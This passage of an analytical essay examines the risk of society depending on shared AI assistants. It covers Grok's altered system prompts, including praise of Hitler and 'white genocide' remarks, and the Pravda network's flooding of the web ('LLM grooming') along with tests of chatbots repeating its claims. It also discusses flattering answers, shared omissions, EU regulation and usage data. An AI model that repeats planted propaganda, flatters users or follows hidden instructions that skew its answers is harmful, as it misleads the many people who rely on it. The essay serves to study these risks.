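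Williams accepts much of this. Hvylya quotes Williams's admission that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. When doctors still advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, an assistant that accurately described the consensus would have repeated this dangerous advice and cited references for it.

A consensus can also become outdated. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for the best business books he had read recently and receiving a list from Claude that began with Friedman's *The World is Flat*, published in 2005. An outdated consensus does little harm in a reading list but could do a lot during an epidemic.

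### Who controls the models and who pays for them

Smith finds Grok reassuring and concludes that owners have difficulty giving their models their own politics. Musk has worked to make Grok less "woke", but Renault and colleagues found that it corrected Republican posts more often than Democratic ones. From Arse to Elbow draws the opposite conclusion from Burn-Murdoch's finding that Grok leaned further right than its rivals, which is presumably what Musk wants. Both conclusions could be correct if an owner can shift a model's general outlook more easily than its account of what a video shows. But even an owner who can't steer a model precisely can release a version whose answers are suddenly much worse, as happened when Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

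So far, owners have also wanted a product that people would pay for. A government that cared more about obedience than sales would accept a less useful assistant. DeepSeek appeared mildly centre-left on questions about American policy, but it has often refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A test based on American opinion surveys would not reveal those refusals. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines a good future in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, and a bad one that resembles George Orwell's *1984*, though citizens could depend on AI equally heavily in both.

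Commercial incentives encourage accuracy most where customers can check the answers. A law firm that receives an invented court case will find out, perhaps from a judge, and may cancel its contract. But hardly anyone checks what an assistant tells a voter about immigration, and the voter may prefer an answer they already agree with. Matthews hopes that large payouts to people harmed by flattering chatbots will push companies to train the flattery out. That could work for delusions that end in injury, but people don't sue over becoming slightly more certain of what they already believed. If companies came to rely on advertising, they would also gain from keeping users talking, and their incentives would start to resemble those of the social media companies whose effects assistants are supposed to correct.

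## How this risk differs from ordinary misinformation

Even if AI assistants ended up with the same incentives as social media, the remedies for social media would not necessarily work on them. Fact-checkers label false claims and publish corrections. That helps when the trouble lies in particular claims and people still have somewhere reliable to check them. Five questions help to tell whether a failure is of that kind or comes from dependence on a shared source:

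1. Is the fault in a single claim, or in the source people use to judge claims?
2. Do the errors strike people separately or all together?
3. Can harm come from answers that are true but selective, or from silence?
4. Does the failure also disable the usual means of correction?
5. Does a fact-check repair the damage, or do people need an independent alternative?

A viral rumour that garlic cures a new respiratory disease is an example of ordinary misinformation. Only one claim is wrong, and it spreads from family to family over days or weeks, so some people hear the doubts before they hear the rumour. Doctors and newspapers still work normally. Once the health ministry says that garlic does nothing, anyone who trusts the ministry can drop the idea.

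Suppose every AI assistant tells parents that fever is the most common early sign of a disease, which is true, but leaves out that people without a fever can spread it. A fact-checker would find no false sentence to label. Parents who asked a second assistant would get the same answer, and they would learn the rest only from someone who had learned it elsewhere.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these two.

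### The Pravda network

In April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a group of websites began republishing material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard had found 207 false claims on the sites.

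Hardly anyone read these sites. One of the English ones averaged 955 visitors a month, although the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The non-profit suspected that the articles were meant for AI. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with material so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it, either from their training or from web searches.

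To see whether this had worked, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. President Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact when asked why he had imposed it.

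NewsGuard's 34% figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see, because two-thirds of the prompts either assumed the falsehood was true or were designed to elicit it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. The test could not show that the large number of articles had caused the answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer another explanation. They conclude that the chatbots they tested had run into "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search turns up whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%)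 cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. All 34 were replies to very specific prompts, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it used only 13 prompts. The two explanations also overlap more than they seem to, since a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything, but targeting is hardly necessary when an extra article costs almost nothing. Their result is stronger evidence against the idea that Pravda had corrupted the models' answers in general, because false claims would then have appeared on familiar topics too.

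Tests in 2026 produced very different figures. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one EU-sanctioned organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without naming their source. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, chose topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claims in about 70% of answers, though often with some doubt or correction.

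The largest test is the most reassuring. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They generated the questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers on the propaganda themes matched the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

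| Test | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, with some hostile prompts | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from famous claims to obscure ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 (from InternetUA) | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, of which Claude stated 28% as true and Mistral 48% |
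| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. Someone who asks an ordinary question about the war is unlikely to encounter the network's claims, but someone who asks about a village no independent reporter has visited may well encounter them. Answers to the same question can also vary. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, the replies ranged from reporting no evidence to presenting the capture as settled fact. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports a more worrying result, that major AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts, though an answer can cite a source without endorsing it.

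Blocking the offending sites doesn't seem to be enough to keep their claims out of an assistant's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. Yet the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often as before (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to mean much). NewsGuard had warned of this in 2025, because the Pravda network copies its material from elsewhere and the originals would remain online. Developers can also filter a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites this way, but that doesn't affect pages an assistant later finds by searching.

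The network also reached some of the places where people check facts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network's sites are cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. Still, this case is mostly ordinary misinformation spreading through a new channel. The falsehoods are separate claims that come from outside the assistant. A reporter can supply the missing information by going to Volnoye and publishing what is there.

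### Three changes to Grok

The Grok episodes of 2025 began inside the assistant. Like other assistants, Grok works from a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the company adds to users' questions. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change many people's answers at once without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to display its instructions found one telling it to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction could have distorted Grok's answers by leaving out evidence, without requiring it to say anything false, and users who had not seen the instruction would have had trouble noticing.

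The next change was much easier to spot because on 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's pay, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

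Publishing Grok's system prompts did not prevent a worse failure. Late on 7 July xAI released an update that, by its own account, brought back old instructions for Grok to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and that the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

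xAI did not say how many replies were affected in May or July. Renault and colleagues' study of fact-checking on X gives a rough idea of the exposure. They counted 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity over about eight months, or roughly 5,000 in an average 16-hour period. Most of those people presumably got normal answers, but they were using the assistant to check whether something was true, so anyone who got a faulty answer got it from the tool they were relying on to correct errors.

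The harm from Grok's faulty replies stayed small because they were public and absurd. People posted screenshots, other users saw the pattern within hours, and every other assistant still worked. Fact-checking each reply would have been nearly useless, since the next one would have had the same fault. Only xAI could fix Grok, and until it did, users had to get their information elsewhere.

### Omissions and silence

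An omission that all the major assistants share would be harder to find than any of Grok's faults. Nobody has documented a clear case with serious consequences, but some tests show assistants failing in the same direction. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) reports how several chatbots answered questions about well-known conspiracy theories. On the Kennedy assassination, all of them described the theories at length, stayed largely noncommittal and treated a range of explanations as possible. Someone comparing their answers would have learned little about how strong the evidence is. The weaker Spanish answers in Greene and Shapiro's voting tests are another example.

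Withholding information does different harm depending on whether people can tell it is being withheld. A writer in the Kyiv Independent tested six AI models on seven well-documented facts about the war in Ukraine. Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer six of the seven questions (86%) in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers in Russian, though the test was too small for the exact percentage to mean much. An English speaker who got a refusal would know to look elsewhere, but a Russian speaker who got a confident answer would have no such warning.

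A loss of information is easiest to notice when a whole AI service is withdrawn. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, it was obvious to users that the models were gone. Fact-checking can't help in such a case because there is no claim to check.

| Case | Where is the fault? | Do errors strike together? | Harm from selection or silence? | Is correction disabled? | What repairs it? |
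|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral rumour | One claim | Mostly not | Rarely | No | A fact-check people trust |
| Pravda network | False claims, plus weak choice of sources by assistants | Partly, on obscure topics | Sometimes, when an answer hides a claim's origin | Partly, through Wikipedia and Community Notes | Reliable reporting that fills the gap |
| Grok, 2025 | The source | Yes, across one assistant | Yes, in February | Partly, for people who used Grok to check posts | New instructions, or another source |
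| Same omission by all major assistants | The sources | Yes | Yes | Largely, because a second assistant agrees | An independent source |
| Withdrawal of a service | The source | Yes | Yes, silence | Yes, for people who had no other way to check | A working alternative |

For the cases near the bottom of the table, the usual responses to misinformation help least and the sceptics' evidence about online misinformation is least relevant. The table doesn't rank the cases by severity, though. A rumour that sets off a riot can do far more damage than an afternoon's outage of an AI assistant.

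### Have broadcasters and search engines done this before?

One could object that none of this is new. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, but Soviet television reported nothing until the evening of 28 April, when it broadcast a short statement after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor, went ahead. The five questions have much the same answers here as they do for an omission shared by every assistant: the fault was in the source, it affected the whole country at once, it worked by silence, the state controlled the newspapers that might have corrected it, and people needed foreign radio to learn more.

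Search engines had some of these features too. Google has handled around 90% of the world's searches for more than a decade, and a change to its ranking can affect all of them. Data voids were a problem for search engines before ChatGPT came out in 2022. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on foreign falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

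The objection is right that this kind of failure is old. The differences are of degree, and three of them matter.

An AI assistant can answer questions on every subject, and it usually combines several sources into one answer. Soviet television couldn't help a viewer identify a rash or fill in a form, so she needed other sources for those things, and she might also have learned about the Chernobyl reactor from them. A search engine covers every subject too, but it traditionally lists several sites, and the reader may notice that they disagree. Someone who has found an assistant right about recipes, train times and tax may also trust it about an outbreak, where they can't judge its answer. The move from lists of links to single answers was gradual, since Google put short answers above its links long before ChatGPT.

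Assistants also answer in private, which can make their errors harder for outsiders to detect. Everyone in the Soviet Union heard the same bulletin, and foreigners could record it and point out what was missing. Grok's worst replies were also public. If the instructions behind them had affected only private conversations, each user would have seen one or two odd answers and might have blamed their own wording. Researchers can ask assistants thousands of test questions, but an answer may depend on what a user said months earlier, which no outsider can see. Search results also vary by person, so assistants differ more from broadcasting than from search in this respect.

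Institutions use the same AI models as the public, whereas hospitals did not rely on television news to write discharge letters. Hacker and colleagues describe how one model can underlie hundreds of other applications, so a single fault appears in many sectors at once. They treat models built into government, policing and finance as a separate level of systemic risk. A patient who has never opened a chatbot could still receive a wrong instruction in a letter written by a model. Officials have used search engines for years, but someone still had to read the results and write the letter, which gave them a chance to notice a mistake.

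These differences shrink, and the objection becomes much stronger, if assistants keep showing sources that disagree, outsiders can test the answers people actually get, and hospitals keep their own references.

### Where EU law and the companies draw the line

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights and people's well-being, and independent auditors will check its work.

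The DSA's approach suits shared sources better than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk because it considers how many people use a service rather than how advanced the model is. Hacker and colleagues also argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better.

But the designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), it applies to the search function but not the chat function. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, only some of ChatGPT's users there. If a parent asks about fever, the DSA's extra duties will apply when ChatGPT looks up the answer, but may not when it answers from its training without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that there is a case for including the chat function anyway, because the Act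 also requires companies to assess "related systems". The Commission has not decided whether the chat function is covered.

Two of the duties are directly relevant to the five questions. OpenAI must consider media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think this should include how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, which are among the independent alternatives people would need. Researchers vetted by regulators will also be able to request data from inside the service to study systemic risks, which could help with the problem of private answers. Other researchers can get only publicly accessible data, which presumably excludes other people's conversations.

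AI companies' safety frameworks approach the subject through persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one category of dangerous capability. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks a capability only if, among other things, the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Even a large change in what millions of people believe would be unlikely to meet that standard if it happened slowly.

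By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The EU's Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation similarly.

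Both companies' rules would fit a campaign that used an assistant to persuade people better than they would fit most of the failures in the table. An assistant doesn't have to be unusually persuasive to mislead parents about fever if they already trust it, and a shared omission or an outage doesn't involve persuasion.

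## How many people depend on AI, and whether they can switch

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These figures can't be added together, because many people use both services and the companies count over different periods. Google reaches even more people through its search engine. It says AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, which answers searches in a conversation, has over 1 billion (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*).

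News surveys give a very different impression. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Only 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and 65% never did. Just 1% said they preferred to get news from chatbots.

### Why both pictures are true

OpenAI's count includes anyone who opened one of its products during the week, even to fix the grammar in one email. Pew asked about only one purpose in one country. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Pew survey of 5,119 adults, which covered more purposes and shows that news is a small part of AI use.

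| What US adults said they ever do, February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Read AI summaries above search results | 60% |
| Use a chatbot for any purpose | 49% |
| Use a chatbot to search for information | 42% |
| Use a chatbot for tasks at work | 38% of employed adults |
| Use a chatbot for medical advice | 20% |
| Use a chatbot for news | 13% |

A parent who asks whether a child without a fever can spread a new disease is seeking medical advice or searching for information. Few people would call that getting the news, even if the outbreak was the top story that day. A fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people, and a wrong answer about medicine can do more harm than one about a senator. AI summaries in search results also reach people who have never chosen to use AI. Another 10% of adults in the survey were unsure whether they had read one.

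People in other countries also use AI less for news than for finding information in general. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. The share using generative AI weekly to find information had risen from 11% to 24% in a year, and the share using it weekly for news from 3% to 6%. More than half had seen an AI-written search answer in the previous week. These figures are from mid-2025, so they probably understate current use.

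News surveys also miss students. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found in 2025 that 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Explaining concepts was among the most common uses. Students who are given a wrong explanation may carry the mistake into their careers.

Surveys of the public also miss people who get AI answers through somebody else. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British family doctors by Blease and colleagues, 20% had used generative AI in their clinical work, and more than a quarter of those users had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. That is only about 6% of the doctors surveyed, but each might see a hundred patients a week, and few of those patients would know their doctor had used AI. Among British journalists, 56% used AI professionally at least once a week, according to a 2025 Reuters Institute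 study by Thurman and colleagues. They mostly used it to transcribe interviews, translate and correct grammar, so their readers were usually getting facts that a person had gathered.

Judging by these numbers, AI assistants already reach enough people for a shared error to matter, but use alone does not amount to dependence. Pew found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But people can only report the errors they spotted, and errors are easiest to spot in news, because other outlets cover the same events. In Pew's February survey, users who thought chatbots made people better informed outnumbered those who thought chatbots made people less informed by more than five to one. They may be right, but a user who had believed a confident falsehood would also feel better informed.

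### One assistant or several

ChatGPT is still the most widely used assistant, though many of its users now use others too. In Pew's February survey, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 24% had used Gemini. Only 49% had used any chatbot, so at most about 5% had used a rival but not ChatGPT, and at least 19% had used both ChatGPT and Gemini. The shares for the seven brands in the survey add up to 116% of adults, so the average chatbot user had tried about 2.4 of them.

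Most chatbot users know that an alternative exists, but far fewer use one regularly. According to Fortune (2026), the app-tracking firm Apptopia found in February that only one in five AI users used more than one app. Pew's figures include assistants built into other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft's software and Meta AI in WhatsApp.

The market has become less concentrated. Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, found that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error. Worldwide, ChatGPT had 46.4% of monthly users of AI assistant apps at the end of May, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Sina's *ChatGPT全球市占率首度跌破50%* (2026).

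ChatGPT looks more dominant when measured by visitors. Comscore also reports that it reached about 69% of all unique visitors to AI assistants in June. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question and Gemini nine counts as a visitor to both, so visitor shares can add up to more than 100%. Visitor share is the better measure of how many people a bad answer could reach, while the share of prompts is closer to how much a country would lose in an outage.

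The American market became less concentrated between January and June. In January, two American prompts chosen at random had about a 53% chance of having gone to the same assistant, roughly what it would be with two assistants of equal size. This chance is the sum of the assistants' squared market shares. By June it was between 35% and 38%, depending on how the smaller companies divided the remaining fifth of prompts, which is about what it would be with two and a half to three equal assistants.

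This makes an outage less dangerous. If ChatGPT had gone down in January and all its users had turned to the other six assistants, those six would have had to handle more than three times their usual load. In June, it would have been double their usual load. The change gives much less protection against a wrong answer about fever, because rival models make many of the same errors.

Switching to web search, which many people see as the obvious fallback if a chatbot fails them, may mean moving from one AI assistant to another, because a Google search now often begins with a summary written by Google's own AI. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google's search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, which the company's chief executive credited to AI. Readers can still leave the assistant by scrolling down to the links below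 the summary, and how many do so matters a great deal to the linked websites.

### Narayanan's forecast

Present use may be a poor guide to dependence in ten years. In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told a journalism conference that chatbots could become a "truth oracle", the place where people go by default to settle questions of fact. He expected people to take "virtually all" straightforward questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, and thought the wider shift was about a decade away (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*).

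Narayanan's main reason is that chatbots now search the web, retrieve documents and write code to analyse data, as well as predicting the next word. Once-common mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have become rare, and he thinks engineers are gradually solving the remaining problems. He said his young children might never experience hallucinations the way adults do now. He compared this with Wikipedia, which teachers once told students to avoid but many people now treat as authoritative. He added that X users already settle arguments by asking Grok.

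He also said, "I'm not saying it's inevitable. I'm not saying it's a good thing," and pointed out that he had never worked in a newsroom. He thought contested questions and storytelling would remain work for journalists.

The forecast is plausible as a description of people's habits. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who never get news from chatbots fell from 75% to 65%. At that rate it would reach zero in about 2033, though adoption nearly always slows before it reaches everyone. Narayanan is also unlikely to exaggerate the speed of change, since he usually argues that new technology spreads slowly.

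The division between settled facts and contested questions is less clear. In the first weeks of an outbreak, for example, whether people without a fever can spread the new disease is contested or unstudied, though a parent would ask about it as a plain matter of fact.

The comparison with Wikipedia also overlooks how errors are corrected. A Wikipedia article shows its sources and edit history, and everyone sees the same page, so a stranger can correct it for all readers. People could come to trust an AI assistant as much without being able to correct it in the same way.

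### When a source disappears

The best evidence on whether people would cope without their AI assistant comes from times when people lost a source of information. Surveys cannot show this, because respondents are bad at predicting how they would cope.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who shared their code on the website GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered while ChatGPT was still blocked.

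The programmers noticed at once and adapted within days, which supports the sceptics. However, many Italians adapted by finding another way to reach ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sharp rise in the use of tools for getting round censorship, and one Italian developer set up a site called PizzaGPT, which passed questions to an OpenAI model. These workarounds would not have helped if ChatGPT itself had been broken or wrong.

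A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, weakens the finding of a general slump. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The same ban today would be a harder test of whether people can work without ChatGPT, which was only four months old then, so few users had had time to forget their old ways of working.

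Shorter outages show what people do when they expect the service to return. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that American share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly in companies that had just been in the news. Some investors apparently traded less rather than turn to brokers, newspapers or search engines. Waiting a few hours to buy a share is harmless and often wise, but a family deciding whether to leave before a flood can't wait.

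Two other outages show that apparently separate alternatives can fail together. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity had problems the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overwhelmed the two smaller services, though nobody confirmed this. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and thousands of other services, including the outage-tracking site Downdetector.

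The longest recent withdrawal of AI models affected only part of one company's range. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Users could still switch to Anthropic's less advanced models or to those of any rival company. Relatively few people were affected, since only 6% of American adults in Pew's February survey had ever used Claude.

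So the case is weak evidence about what would happen if ChatGPT disappeared, but it does illustrate the work involved in switching. A hospital that has spent months checking how one model writes its discharge letters has to check the replacement too, and 19 days may not be long enough. The withdrawal also showed that a government can remove a leading source of information overnight. Competition between companies would not help if the same order covered all of them.

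#### What people fail to replace

An older case suggests that people replace most of what they lose, but not all of it. Google News, which gathers headlines from many publishers, shut down in Spain in December 2014 because a new law would have made it pay them. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared Spaniards who had used the service with similar people who had not. The former users' total news reading fell by about 20%. Their visits to the publishers' own sites fell by about 10%, although those sites were all still free and easy to reach.

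The kind of news people stopped reading when they lost Google News matters more than the amount. They mostly gave up breaking news, serious news, and stories that their favourite publishers didn't cover well. Small publishers lost the most readers. People went back to the few sites they already knew, and missed stories they wouldn't have known to look for. AI assistants bring people much more information they wouldn't have known to look for than Google News did, so people who lost access to an assistant might miss more.

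People can also fail to notice that a source has stopped carrying some kinds of information. In August 2023 Meta blocked all news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, to avoid paying publishers under another new law. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in *Old News, New Reality* that only 22% of Canadians knew about the ban. News outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Both were still full of posts, including posts about politics, so most users did not notice that the news was missing. If an AI assistant stopped covering one subject but still answered questions about everything else, its users might also go a year without realising that they needed another source.

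### When nobody has to switch

In all these cases, somebody took a source away. But an assistant that gives wrong answers stays available, so people have to decide for themselves to stop using it.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues, tested whether people would change search engines if switching were almost effortless. The experiment, conducted with American desktop computer users, required some Google users to choose between Google and Microsoft's Bing. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing a setting was not what kept people with Google.

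The researchers offered others money to use Bing for two weeks, and about a third of those who accepted chose to stay with it afterwards. Most people had never tried Bing seriously and thought it was worse than it was. For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many of these users, who were not loyal to either search engine, never changed it back.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that correcting people's beliefs and removing every obstacle to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. Google would still have most of the market, because many people prefer it. A large market share is therefore partly a sign of quality, not just of dependence. But the experiment also shows that few people switch, even when it is easy, if they have no reason to think about it. Google clearly understood this, as it paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search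 engine on other companies' phones and browsers, according to evidence at its American antitrust trial.

People seem to switch AI assistants more readily than search engines, at least for now. ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell by 20 percentage points in about five months, while Google has dominated web search for more than a decade. This supports the sceptics' claim that users will switch. But Gemini grew partly through products people already had, such as Android phones, so its growth is weak evidence that users would leave an assistant over a false answer.

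Chen and Yang's 2019 study, *The Impact of Media Censorship*, comes closest to testing whether people will look for better information when their usual sources mislead them. They offered university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to an easy-to-use tool that got round China's internet censorship. Nearly half of the students never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time reading foreign news.

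A second group got the same tool, along with four months of newsletters and quizzes that offered small prizes for answers they could find in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students began reading it and kept reading after the prizes stopped. They also became better informed about politically sensitive events. This suggests that students in the first group had underestimated what they were missing, much as Google users underestimated Bing, and were not simply uninterested.

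The students passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but the effect was small. This is some evidence against the argument that a few alert people can warn everyone else, though these students had grown up with censorship and may have been wary of discussing banned topics.

In both experiments, a short period of practice did far more than removing the obstacles. If the same is true of AI assistants, telling people that other sources exist will achieve little, while getting them to use one occasionally, before anything goes wrong, might achieve much more. Schools could do this cheaply, for example by having pupils answer some questions from a textbook and others from an assistant, then asking why the answers differ.

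### Whether the alternatives are weakening

People can switch away from AI only if other sources still exist. Three kinds of source have lost visitors or contributors since ChatGPT appeared, though AI is not the only reason for any of these losses.

#### News publishers

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. These figures, from the traffic measurement company Chartbeat, appeared in January 2026 in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*. News executives surveyed by the Institute expected search traffic to fall by a further 43% over three years.

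AI summaries may lead people to click on fewer search results. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. Part of the gap between 15% and 8% may exist because summaries tend to appear for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway.

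Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, they were too rare at the time of Pew's study to cut total clicks by a third. Only about 18% of the searches in the study produced a summary. If clicks fell from 15% to 8% in those searches and stayed the same in the rest, total clicks would fall by only 18% × 7/15, or about 8%. For a fall of a third, summaries would have to appear in about 70% of searches. Summaries became much more common during 2025, but other things changed as well. November 2024 had an American presidential election, when far more people than usual search for news, so some of the American fall would have happened without AI. Google also changes its rankings constantly, and younger readers have been moving to video.

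A newspaper whose subscribers open its app every morning may hardly notice a loss of search traffic. Publishers that depend on showing advertisements to passing visitors are in the most danger. The essay *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, published by the Reuters Institute, argues that when people read AI answers without clicking through to the sources, this will starve the institutions that produce the facts in those answers.

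Publishers might recover some of the money by charging AI companies for their work. But Narayanan called the imbalance of power between the two sides the "real crisis", according to *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newspaper needs to appear in a chatbot's answers more than the AI company needs any one newspaper, so the price tends to be less than the journalism is worth. This could happen even if AI companies depended heavily on journalism as a whole.

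#### Wikipedia

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views of Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in recent months compared with the same months of 2024. The fall became clear only after the Foundation found that an apparent surge in visitors from Brazil that spring came from automated programs built to look like people, and removed them from the count. The Foundation blamed both generative AI and young people's habit of looking for information on social video platforms.

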